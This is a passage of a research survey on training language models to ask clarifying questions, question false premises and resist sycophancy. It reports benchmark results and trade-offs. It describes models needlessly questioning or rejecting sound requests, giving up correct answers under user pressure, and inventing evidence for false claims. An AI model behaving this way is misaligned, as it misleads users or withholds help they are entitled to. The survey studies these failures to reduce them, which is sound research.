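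Removing the relevance stage reduced the share of issues solved to 32.0%, and removing the answerability stage reduced it to 24.4%. The researchers take the second result as evidence that unanswerable questions harm the agent, but the agent still solved slightly more issues than it did with no questions. The share of answerable questions doesn't explain the results by itself. After supervised fine-tuning alone, 38.2% of the model's questions were answerable, but the agent solved only 24.2% of issues, perhaps because the model asked only 1.5 questions per issue.

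### Rewarding questions against a checklist

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) uses a checklist instead of weights. Its test, AskBench, turns existing question-and-answer pairs into conversations and lists what the assistant must settle in each one. In the missing-information half, a model removes facts from a complete question. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. The checklist then includes his age, his medical history, how suddenly the pain began and his ECG findings.

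In the false-premise half, the question keeps its facts, but the user confidently adds a false claim. One user says that the diabetes drug metformin works mainly by stimulating insulin secretion, and the assistant has to correct this before answering. Each half contains 400 conversations covering mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. The assistant normally has three turns and must answer on the last. A single model acts as both the judge and the simulated user.

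The training reward for an earlier turn depends on $c$, the number of checklist items that the latest question targets, out of $m$:

$$r = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the model answers already} \\ -0.8 & \text{if it asks but } c = 0 \\ 0.8 & \text{if } 0 < c < m \\ 1 & \text{if } c = m. \end{cases}$$

On the last turn, the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and −2 for asking another question. Unlike CLARITI's reward, this one does not depend on how important each item is, so a question about one minor item out of six gets the same reward as a question about the other five.

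Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each half, and tested both versions on both halves. In the table, "all settled" is the share of conversations in which the model dealt with the whole checklist before answering, and "needless" is the share in which it asked at least one more question after finishing the checklist.

| Test and model | Accuracy | All settled | Needless |
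|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information: before training | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Missing information: trained on missing information | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Missing information: trained on false premises | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |
| False premises: before training | 44.3% | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| False premises: trained on missing information | 62.8% | 64.1% | 21.0% |
| False premises: trained on false premises | 54.8% | 89.4% | 46.3% |

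Both kinds of training improved accuracy on both tests, but correcting more errors didn't always lead to more correct answers. On false premises, the model trained to correct them settled far more checklists than the other model but was eight points less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of the missing-information questions correctly even though it settled the checklist in only 12.4% of conversations. Apparently, a strong model can often guess what the user left out or answer correctly without it. The next section covers other methods for false premises.

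Some of the accuracy gain may not come from asking questions. On complete questions that the model had to answer at once, missing-information training raised its accuracy from 50.6% to 75.8% on a general reasoning test and from 65.3% to 93.6% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. False-premise training raised the MedQA score to 99.2%, above Gemini's 94.3%. This is surprising for a model with seven billion parameters, and learning to ask questions doesn't obviously explain it. The model may have become better at answering, or at answering in a way the judge accepts, since the same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. An outside judge confirmed that the model trained on missing information beat the original on the missing-information half of AskBench.

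The training also made the model ask questions when it didn't need to. Before training, it always answered clear instructions from another test, IN3, directly. It answered them directly only 62.5% of the time after missing-information training and 50% after false-premise training. The test may include as few as eight clear instructions, since every published score on them is a multiple of one eighth. The change is still unsurprising, because every training question contained a gap or an error and the reward always penalised an early answer.

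A stricter version of AskBench requires the model to only ask a question in its first turn and to answer in its second. Accuracy on missing information rose from 1.8% to 27.1% after training on that half. Gemini scored 1.0% on the strict false-premise test, largely because it answered immediately in 387 of the 400 conversations. The strict score mostly reflects how well a model follows an unusual rule, since a user who gets the correction and the right answer in one reply is no worse off.

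### Rewarding new information

*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward, which depends only on whether a question elicits new information. The assistant is given writing tasks from 266 professionals in 25 fields, including medicine, law and civil engineering. It sees each task's aim and the facts to use, but not the expert's procedure or the required content and format. A question earns 1 if the simulated user would need at least one hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise. After up to five questions, GPT-4o writes the document, and a model judge calculates the share of required items it contains.

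Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's conversation score from 0.50 to 0.65. The improvement was larger in the humanities (0.45 to 0.71) than in technology (0.48 to 0.53). According to the abstract, human annotators favoured the trained model's questions by 42% and the resulting outlines by 28%.

This reward counts a trivial piece of new information as much as a decisive one. The final score also favors asking what the document should contain, because the required items come from the hidden specification that the simulated user can read, and the answer can reveal part of the marking scheme. A real client might not have such a list ready.

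Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic conversations lowered the same model's score to 0.46 and GPT-4o's from 0.51 to 0.47. In Zhao and colleagues' work, imitation improved accuracy on missing information to 42.5% but reduced the model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, from 0.526 to 0.247. Imitation worked much better in the earlier shopping test, where a program could compute the best question at every step. Open-ended tasks have no such program, and example conversations seem to teach a model how questions sound without reliably teaching it which one to ask.

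### Recovering a deleted fact

Toles, Huang and Yu (2025) measure the value of a single clarifying question in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*. They use HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that require several facts, and delete one necessary fact from the text supplied with each. In one example, the question is when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born. The remaining text identifies the composer as Terry Riley but no longer includes his birth date, so a good clarifying question would be "When was Terry Riley born?"

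A second model replies by choosing one fact from a list that contains the deleted sentence and, on average, 39 distractors, such as facts about other composers. A third model then answers the original trivia question with the chosen fact added. The measure is the share of the lost performance that the question recovers,

$$\rho = 100 \times \frac{R_r - R_i}{R_c - R_i},$$

where $R_i$ is the third model's score with the fact missing, $R_c$ its score with all the facts and $R_r$ its score after the reply. If these scores are 40, 60 and 50, the question has recovered 50%.

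Llama 3 8B's questions recovered 26.9%, while a program that repeated the trivia question recovered 22.5%. Toles and colleagues then had Llama write questions until one retrieved the deleted fact, up to a limit of 40 attempts, and fine-tuned it on the successful ones. This raised recovery to 37.2% without any human examples. GPT-4o reached 41.7% without this training. On a smaller set of 400 questions, GPT-4o's questions recovered about half as much as those written by one of the researchers.

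Retrieving a missing fact could improve only about 28% of the examples, partly because the final model sometimes already knew the fact or could guess the answer without it. Toles and colleagues suspect that repeating the question worked because the second model, unlike a person, favoured facts with many of the same words in its replies.

### Testing the trained questions on people

In an October 2026 study, Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with simulated users to ask questions about incomplete image requests, then tested it with real users. To create the requests, a model split each detailed description of a photograph into at least 20 details, hid between one and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as a short request. Qwen3-8B asked questions and then wrote a full description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in that description, so this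 training, unlike CLARITI's, rewarded the result of the whole conversation.

With a patient simulated user and one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details, up from 27.7% before training. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about as many after training (13.6%) as before (14.8%). These results are stronger evidence than AskBench's that the model learned to ask better questions rather than just guess better.

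The preregistered human study included 76 native English speakers, who completed 456 rounds. Each person did three rounds with the original model and three with the trained one, in random order. In each round, they saw a photograph, wrote a request and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping when they chose. The system then generated one image. The researchers promised participants a bonus for matching the photograph closely. They lowered the planned minimum session time from 30 to 25 minutes, which affected three participants.

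| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Tokens the model generated | 5,563 | 2,698 |

The similarity gain compares the final image with one generated from the participant's first request. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely the numerical representations of two images align. After adjustment for the photograph and the number of answers, the trained model's advantage was 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.024). The advantage was clear when people answered three to five questions, but not when they answered none or one. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that higher similarity doesn't necessarily mean greater satisfaction, so it is uncertain how much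 the improvement matters in practice.

The trained model generated fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model produces) because its private reasoning was shorter. With the photograph and the number of answers held equal, it used 1,551 fewer reasoning tokens and 131 more visible tokens per round.

The trained model's questions were broader and, after adjustment, about 21 words longer than the original model's. The original model asked questions such as "What color are the lanterns?", whereas the trained one asked what details the background should include. It also asked fewer yes-or-no questions. People's answers became about 17 words longer, with more complete sentences, more typing mistakes and less hedging. One answer to the original model was just "Brown table", while an answer to the trained model described the posture and gaze of two cats. People answered fewer questions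 and finished about a minute and a half sooner with the trained model, but they read and wrote more.

This seems to contradict CLARITI's preference for small, specific questions. The difference may come from what the user knows. Someone looking at a photograph can easily describe its whole background, but someone reporting a software fault may not know which details matter. The human study also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so it can't show whether a larger model or a carefully written prompt would have done better.

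### What simulated users hide

Simulated users make this training affordable, but they are usually more patient than people. Pranav M R and colleagues tried to correct for this by training with an impatient simulated user, who stopped answering after a preset, random number of questions. This didn't help, even in tests with other impatient simulated users. The resulting model recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained with patient users.

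One problem may be that the simulated user's patience was drawn in advance, so it didn't depend on the questions. Real participants answered about two fewer questions with the better model, which this kind of simulation can't reproduce. The researchers suggest that people stop when they feel they have communicated enough. If so, a realistic simulation would need to estimate how much the user thinks is left to say.

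Simulated users also know the answer. CLARITI's user reads the full issue, AskBench's has the checklist, and Huang and colleagues' has the hidden specification. Toles and colleagues point out that people can usually explain what they want but may not know a relevant fact. They suggest, for example, asking whether someone earned more than a certain amount, because that is easier to recall than an exact figure. If a simulated user can supply every fact equally easily, training doesn't reward the model for choosing questions that are easier to answer.

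Users may also be able to find out more than the original text contains. Someone reporting a fault could run a command and share the new output, but CLARITI's reward would count a question asking for it as unanswerable if the output wasn't in the original issue. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the issue contains. The image study didn't test uncertain users either, since its participants could look at the photograph throughout. Someone with only a vague idea of the picture they want might find "What should the background include?" much harder to answer.

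Finally, simulated users tend to reply helpfully and fully. Pranav M R and colleagues told their simulated user to reveal one detail at a time and only when asked, then checked 667 of its answers to the trained model. The simulated user rarely volunteered information, but 31% of its answers contained at least two hidden details. For 81% of the details it revealed, the model had asked about the general topic, not the specific property. Broad questions therefore worked well in training, which may be why the model learned to ask them. They also worked with participants who expected a bonus for accuracy, but a busy user might give much shorter answers.

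Zhao and colleagues tried two other models as the simulated user on 50 conversations and found broadly similar replies. This makes it less likely that their results depend on which model plays the user, but all three models were instructed to play a cooperative user who knows the facts. In the net-value formula, such a user can inflate $g$, the accuracy gained from a warranted question, while leaving out $c$, the friction it causes.

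## Training a model to question a false premise

More information from the user doesn't help if the question contains an error. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google answered the title question with "Thomas Edison". That answer gives readers no reason to doubt that Edison was a linguist.

### Extracting and checking the assumptions

Kim and colleagues proposed a pipeline of three steps, which most later methods follow:

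1. **Extract.** Certain words signal an assumption. "Fred's sister" assumes that Fred has a sister, and "which linguist invented" assumes that some linguist did. A set of grammatical rules turns the question into the statement "Some linguist invented the lightbulb".
2. **Check.** A model compares the statement with a source, such as a Wikipedia article, and finds nothing that supports it.
3. **Answer or correct.** If every assumption passes, the system answers as usual. Here one fails, so the system explains that it has too little evidence that any linguist invented the lightbulb.

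Newer versions use a language model for all three steps, and many go on to answer the corrected question.

The extraction rules worked fairly well. Of the 162 assumptions they produced, 134 were real assumptions of the question. The mistakes included reading "Bachelor's degree" as a claim that someone called Bachelor has a degree. Checking the assumptions is harder because sources rarely state what isn't the case. An article on the lightbulb, for example, wouldn't normally mention that its inventor wasn't a linguist. The checker therefore has to reject assumptions that the article doesn't support, so it can't tell a false assumption from a true one that the article leaves out.

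People seem to want to know why a question can't be answered. Five raters compared replies to 100 questions with failed assumptions, and they clearly preferred replies that named the failed assumption to replies that only called the question unanswerable. But the researchers had picked the questions and the failed assumptions by hand, so the raters never saw a mistaken correction.

### Fine-tuning on matched questions

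Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, trained models to question false premises without a separate pipeline. They first asked several large models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. The models compared the sizes of the eggs, but when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, most correctly said no. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had the knowledge and needed training to use it. In their table, however, MACAW, the 11-billion-parameter model that became their best performer, answered yes to both questions, so it is less clear that this model had the knowledge.

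Twenty annotators wrote 2,365 questions with false premises, then changed each one as little as possible to make its premises true. For example, a request for software developed by Edison became one for software developed by Bill Gates. Without these matched pairs, a model could learn to recognise the annotators' style instead of the error. During training, the model first wrote "tricky question" or "true question", then an explanation or an answer. An extra training signal applied to the label alone, because the label is only a couple of words and the explanation would otherwise have dominated training.

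The trained model also started calling ordinary questions tricky. Hu and colleagues reduced this by replaying ordinary questions from another dataset, ARC-DA, during the same training:

| Training of MACAW | False premises caught | Ordinary questions called tricky | Answer quality on ordinary questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0.0% | 55.0 |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| 256 pairs and ordinary questions | 72.1% | 1.8% | 30.4 |
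| All 1,187 training pairs | 88.8% | 12.6% | 32.3 |
| All pairs and ordinary questions | 85.6% | 1.4% | 49.1 |

Replay reduced false alarms on ARC-DA questions to 1.4%, although the model still answered ordinary questions less well than before training. The 1.4% understates how often the model raises false alarms on harder cases, because ARC-DA questions look quite different from the false-premise ones. On matched questions with sound premises, the published precision and recall imply that the same model raised a false alarm about 12% of the time.

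These false premises were also obvious. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) reports that newer models easily handle questions such as what colour human wings usually are. Its own 700 questions require several steps. One asks which Iranian wrestler won the 125 kg freestyle gold at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried Iran's flag. A model has to work out that this was Rio in 2016, then that no Iranian won that event. But every question has a false premise, and the correct choice is always "I do not know", so a model that always chose it would get full marks.

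### Asking for a missing condition

A maths problem can contain a less visible false premise, that its numbers are enough to solve it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, give the example of Kylar, who wants to buy 16 glasses when every second glass costs 60% of the full price, but the problem omits the full price. In one reply, the model assumes $10 and gives a total of $128. In a second, it declines to answer, which is reasonable but leaves the user to find what is missing. In a third, it asks for the price, is told $5 and correctly gives $64.

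To train the third kind of reply, the researchers started from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They had a large model, DeepSeek-V3, mark the key facts in each problem, remove one at random and smooth out the wording. For a harder test, DeepSeek-V3 also added a distracting detail. It then tried each test problem 16 times, and the researchers discarded the problems it usually answered without asking a question, those where it usually spotted the missing fact and reached the solution after one question, and those it never solved.

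For supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B wrote the example conversations, with a hint in its prompt when a fact was missing. Reinforcement learning then used GRPO with the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{asks, fact missing}] - 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{asks, nothing missing}],$$

where each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A refusal earns nothing, so the model has to ask for the missing fact to do better. The training data also included the original, complete problems, where a needless question costs half a point. AskBench's training had neither complete questions nor this penalty.

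The table gives Qwen's results with its "thinking mode" switched on, so the model writes out its reasoning before it replies. Llama has no such mode.

| Model | Complete problems: correct | Complete problems: asked needlessly | Missing fact: correct | Missing fact and distraction: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, before training | 87.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, supervised and reinforcement | 85.8% | 5.9% | 74.0% | 41.1% |
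| Qwen3-8B, before training | 94.6% | 0.1% | 44.9% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement only | 92.3% | 5.0% | 85.5% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 64.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised and reinforcement | 75.7% | 12.6% | 74.5% | 48.3% |

Qwen3-8B gained 40.6 points on problems with a missing fact and lost 2.4 on complete ones, so the training helps overall if more than about one problem in 18 is incomplete. Reinforcement learning seems to matter for keeping needless questions low. After supervised fine-tuning alone, Llama asked them on 30.9% of complete problems. Data quality matters too. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on unfiltered problems, with thinking off, needless questions rose from 7.7% to 12.5%, probably because some of the supposedly incomplete problems were still solvable and the reward encouraged the model to ask about them.

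The test made the task easier by always telling the model to ask if it couldn't answer, and by giving the simulated user the complete problem. Qwen3-8B asked for something in 94.8% of the distracting problems but still solved only 49.4%, so it presumably often asked for the wrong thing. On a separate set of harder maths problems, training raised the same model's accuracy from 17.3% to 59.6%. Every problem in that set had a missing premise, so the result can't show whether training also led the model to ask more needless questions there.

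School arithmetic is also an unusually easy setting, because a model can tell from the text alone that a number is missing, whereas it needs some knowledge of the world to reject a factual premise.

### What challenges cost on sound questions

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested factual premises in August 2026. They used four benchmarks that contain both false-premise and sound questions:

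- (QA)² has real search queries, such as one that assumes the Titanic was built in Southampton.
- CREPE has questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.
- Syn-QA² has artificial pairs made by swapping names in a database. One asks in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.
- Cancer-Myth has questions about cancer that a language model wrote and physicians checked.

In the baseline, the model answered questions without being told about false premises. Two methods changed only the prompt. Self-Dual-Critique has the model look for errors before it replies, and FP Identification has it first decide whether the question contains a false assumption. GEPA searches automatically for a better prompt, and the researchers ran it once on false-premise questions alone and once on both kinds of question. Three methods were versions of the extract-and-check pipeline, including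 PreWoMe, in which the model comments on the assumptions and plans its reply. FAITH switches off parts of the network that earlier researchers had linked to accepting false premises. The last method was fine-tuning modeled on Hu and colleagues' approach.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen tested these methods on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models, but ran the more resource-intensive ones on only one or two of the models. They also varied the evidence the models could see, from none to a full set of passages, and tested web search with Gemini only.

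A model judge scored each reply from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the reply clearly corrected the error in a false-premise question, or answered a sound question without questioning anything. The scale for sound questions didn't measure whether the answer was right, so a confident wrong answer could score 5.

In almost every setting, methods that did better on false premises did worse on sound questions. To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers needed to know how common false premises are. They labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and found a false premise in about 13. They then weighted the two scores accordingly:

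$$\text{overall score} = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T,$$

where $V_F$ is the average score on false-premise questions and $V_T$ the average on sound ones. The table applies this to Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth without any passages. The averages come from the published distributions of scores, and the column with equal weights shows how the methods would rank on a test where half the questions had a false premise.

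| Method | False-premise questions | Sound questions | Equal weights | Weights 0.13 and 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 2.19 | 5.00 | 3.60 | 4.63 |
| GEPA, both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 3.95 | 4.65 |
| Self-Dual-Critique | 3.16 | 3.90 | 3.53 | 3.80 |
| Extract and check | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.59 | 3.80 |
| PreWoMe | 4.52 | 3.64 | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| FP Identification | 4.70 | 1.21 | 2.96 | 1.66 |
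| GEPA, false premises only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 3.73 | 2.86 |

With equal weights, PreWoMe is the best method in the table. With 13% false premises, it falls almost a full point behind plain answering.

The break-even explains why. If a method gains $G$ points on false-premise questions and loses $L$ on sound ones, it improves the overall score only if

$$0.13\,G > 0.87\,L, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{G}{L} > \frac{0.87}{0.13} \approx 6.7.$$

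To break even, a method must therefore gain about 6.7 points on the other questions for each point it loses on sound ones. Scores run from 1 to 5, so the largest possible gain is four points, and a method that loses more than 0.6 points on sound questions can't make up for it. PreWoMe gained 2.33 points and lost 1.36, or about 1.7 points gained for each point lost.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen conclude that plain answering is the best method at this rate. That fits the overall pattern, but GEPA tuned on both kinds of question roughly matches it on Cancer-Myth. Without passages, GEPA gained 0.82 and lost 0.11, which puts it just ahead, and the two methods tie at 4.65 when averaged over all the evidence settings. On the Reddit questions, again without passages, the same approach gained about 0.44 and lost about 0.40, and that gain is far too small to offset the loss at this rate. A few settings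 had no trade-off. On Syn-QA² without passages, for example, PreWoMe improved a small Gemma model on both kinds of question, partly because plain Gemma had often failed to answer the sound ones normally.

### How common false premises are

All of this depends heavily on the 13% rate, which comes from a small sample. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 8% to 21%, which would put the break-even ratio anywhere from about 12 down to 4. The annotators disagreed on 15% of the questions, slightly more than the share found to have false premises. They also discarded questions they couldn't judge without expert knowledge. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen acknowledge that false premises may be more common in fields such as medicine and law, where people know less about what they are asking. Applying the WildChat rate to cancer questions, as the table above does,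 may therefore underrate the methods that challenge premises more often.

Earlier estimates look higher, at 25% for CREPE and 21% for Kim and colleagues. But the 21% is a share of only the unanswerable questions, which made up about half of a large set of Google searches, so it is nearer 11% of all the questions. The 21% also includes any assumption that the linked Wikipedia article did not support, and some of those were probably true.

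### Why true assumptions fail the check

To find the source of the trade-off, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen tested the checking step alone. They gave models assumptions that people had already extracted or that came directly from the database, so extraction errors couldn't affect the result:

| Checker and evidence | Cancer-Myth: false ones rejected | Cancer-Myth: true ones accepted | Syn-QA²: false ones rejected | Syn-QA²: true ones accepted |
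|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 97% | 22% | 96% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 94% | 42% | 95% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all passages | 100% | 7% | 97% | 9% |

Most checkers rejected more than 90% of the false assumptions on Cancer-Myth, but none accepted even half of the true ones. When given all the passages, Qwen rejected nearly every assumption, so its perfect score on the false ones is little evidence that it can tell true from false. A version of Llama trained on clinical text accepted between 21% and 33% of the true assumptions, depending on the evidence it was given. Some general models accepted fewer, but ordinary Llama accepted 42% when given four passages.

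The checkers still reject any assumption they can't confirm, a weakness they share with Kim and colleagues' 2021 pipeline. One rejected assumption is enough to trigger a correction, so a question with more assumptions is more likely to be corrected wrongly. If a checker accepts each true assumption 76% of the time and its errors are independent, a question with three true assumptions avoids a correction only 44% of the time.

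Some of the rejections on Cancer-Myth, however, may be reasonable. In one sound question, a man says his pregnant wife's oncologist recommended ending the pregnancy before treatment for breast cancer, and asks about surrogacy agencies. The annotators turned this into the assumption that doctors recommend terminating a pregnancy as part of breast cancer treatment. That is doubtful as a general statement, even though the man's account of his own case may be accurate. The full pipeline also did less harm than the checker's accuracy suggests. Without passages, Gemini's checker rejected 67% of the true assumptions, but the final replies seriously challenged only 32% of the sound questions. The checker is probably the main cause of the trade-off, but these results don't show how much of it comes from the other steps.

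Web search helped Gemini correct more false premises in its plain answers on Syn-QA² (89% received the top score, up from 76%) without making it challenge sound questions more often. The small models had no web search and relied on passages the researchers had collected, so their results may understate what they could do.

Fine-tuning failed in a different way. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on false-premise questions about cancer, mixed with sound questions from ARC-DA, because Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its sound questions. Afterwards the model corrected most of the false premises, but it also rejected every sound question about cancer as wrong. The training data contained no sound questions about cancer, so the model could tell the two groups apart by topic alone.

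On CREPE, where the sound training questions came from the same forum as the false-premise ones, the model challenged very few sound questions. But it also corrected only 19% of the false premises, down from 24% before training. Replaying ordinary questions therefore isn't enough. The sound questions have to resemble the false-premise ones, and the model still needs the knowledge to tell them apart. These results come from one small model on two benchmarks, and larger models might do better.

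### Whether reasoning helps

A model that reasons before it replies has more chance to notice a bad assumption. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested this in December 2025 with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. A model then judged whether each reply agreed with the claim.

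Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. Their test had roughly as many false claims as true ones. The last column below reweights the changes to 13% false and 87% true, leaving out a small group of claims with mixed evidence:

| Model | Change on true claims | Change on false claims | Change at 13% false |
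|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | +10.9 | +13.0 | +11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +12.4 | +1.6 | +11.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | −0.2 | +5.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.0 | +5.1 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −2.7 | +6.6 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −7.0 | +12.5 | −4.5 |

With this weighting, only two of the six models clearly benefit, mostly because they became better at confirming true claims. Qwen 3 8B improves on false claims but does worse overall. The weighting is only illustrative, because the claims aren't a sample of what people ask, and a noncommittal reply to a true claim counts as wrong even if it challenges nothing.

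Reasoning also made replies more decisive, including the wrong ones. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed some uncertainty in its reasoning, but in most of those cases it then made small factual errors that added up to a confident argument for the claim. About 12% of the 240 replies contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a piece of writing.

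The results for reasoning are less favourable on BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev on Arena's website. It has 100 questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics but make no sense. Three model judges decide whether each reply clearly rejects the question, partly recognises the problem or answers as if the question were valid. Arena's results are undated, but they include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they date from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, compared with 78% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 48% for GPT-5.4, 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for GPT-4o-mini. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and in several model families it lowered the score.

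The differences between developers are large, and Arena takes them as a sign that training can produce this behaviour. But the benchmark has the same gap as MultiHoax, because all 100 questions are nonsense and Arena describes no sensible ones for comparison. A model that rejected every question would score 100%, so the ranking can't show whether Claude is better at telling sense from nonsense or just more likely to object. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also one of the three judges, and Arena's page gives two different scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 74% and 79%.

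Arena suggests that reasoning can hurt because developers train models to use it to solve whatever problem they receive. The maths experiments by Wang, Lin and colleagues fit that explanation. Before they trained Qwen3-8B, switching on thinking lowered its accuracy on problems with a missing fact from 55.6% to 44.9%, as the model speculated about the missing number. After reinforcement learning with a reward for asking, thinking raised accuracy from 81.7% to 85.5%. The harm from reasoning may be harder to fix with training when the model has to check facts. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the Cancer-Myth assumptions without any passages, it accepted 33% of the true ones without reasoning and only 22% with it.

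## Training a model to disagree with a user and still accept correction

When a model corrects a false premise, the user may dispute the correction, and the model then has to decide whether to change its answer. For a question with one right answer, there are four cases:

| | The user's reply is wrong | The user's reply is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model was right at first | Keep the answer | Confirm the answer |
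| The model was wrong at first | Reject the user's answer and look again | Adopt the user's answer |

A sycophantic model gives up a correct answer because a user wrongly objects to it. Training against sycophancy over-corrects if it also makes the model reject true claims or valid corrections.

A test that includes only wrong users can't tell judgement from stubbornness. Suppose, for illustration, that users dispute 100 answers. The model was right on 60 of them, and on the other 40 the user supplies the right answer. One model never changes its mind. Another gives up 20% of its right answers and accepts 90% of the valid corrections. On a test with only wrong users, the stubborn model scores 100% and the other scores 80%. Over all 100 disputes, though, the stubborn model ends up with 60 right answers and the other with 84. Leaving aside disputes in which both sides are wrong, the share of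 right answers afterwards is

$$a(1-Y) + (1-a)\,U,$$

where $a$ is the share of disputed answers that were right at first, $Y$ is how often the model gives up a right answer (yielding) and $U$ is how often it accepts a valid correction (updating). A test with only wrong users measures $Y$ alone, so training could lower $U$ without anyone noticing.

A user can also be right without giving the model a good reason to change its answer, for example by writing only "I think it was 1912". Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported guess can be true. The model should probably still accept 1912 if it recognises the date as right, which may be easier than recalling it unprompted.

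### Making the user's opinion uninformative

*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early remedy for sycophancy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as fine-tuning on synthetic data that separates the truth from the user's opinion. In an invented example, the claim "17 is a prime number" appears once with a user who agrees and once with a user who disagrees, and the target reply calls it true both times. The model can't match both targets by always agreeing with the user or by always contradicting them.

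If users are wrong in most of the training examples, a user's belief in a claim becomes a sign that the claim is false, and the model can learn to disagree automatically.

Something like this may have happened in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which tested the method on versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters each. When a question included a user's wrong claim, the untrained models answered only 7% to 12% correctly. Training on synthetic data raised this to 20% to 24%, still less than half of what the models scored without the claim. When a model had answered wrongly and the user suggested the right answer, the trained versions accepted it only 27% to 47% of the time.

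Beigi and colleagues tested a rival to their own method, and the rival might do better if its inventors tuned it. They also say this kind of training often harms general ability, but they cite other researchers for that claim and measured ordinary accuracy only for their own method.

### Training for the same answer with and without the opinion

Consistency training needs no answer key, because the model supplies its own target replies:

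1. The model answers a plain multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers add a user's preference for a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give its original reply to the altered question.

Irpan and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user:

| Model | Avoided the wrong suggestion: before | Avoided the wrong suggestion: after | Ordinary accuracy: before | Ordinary accuracy: after |
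|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

The four Gemma models improved by about ten points or more without losing ordinary accuracy. Gemini had less room to improve and lost about a point of accuracy. Training on the model's own current replies seems to matter. When the researchers trained Gemini on old replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its ordinary accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

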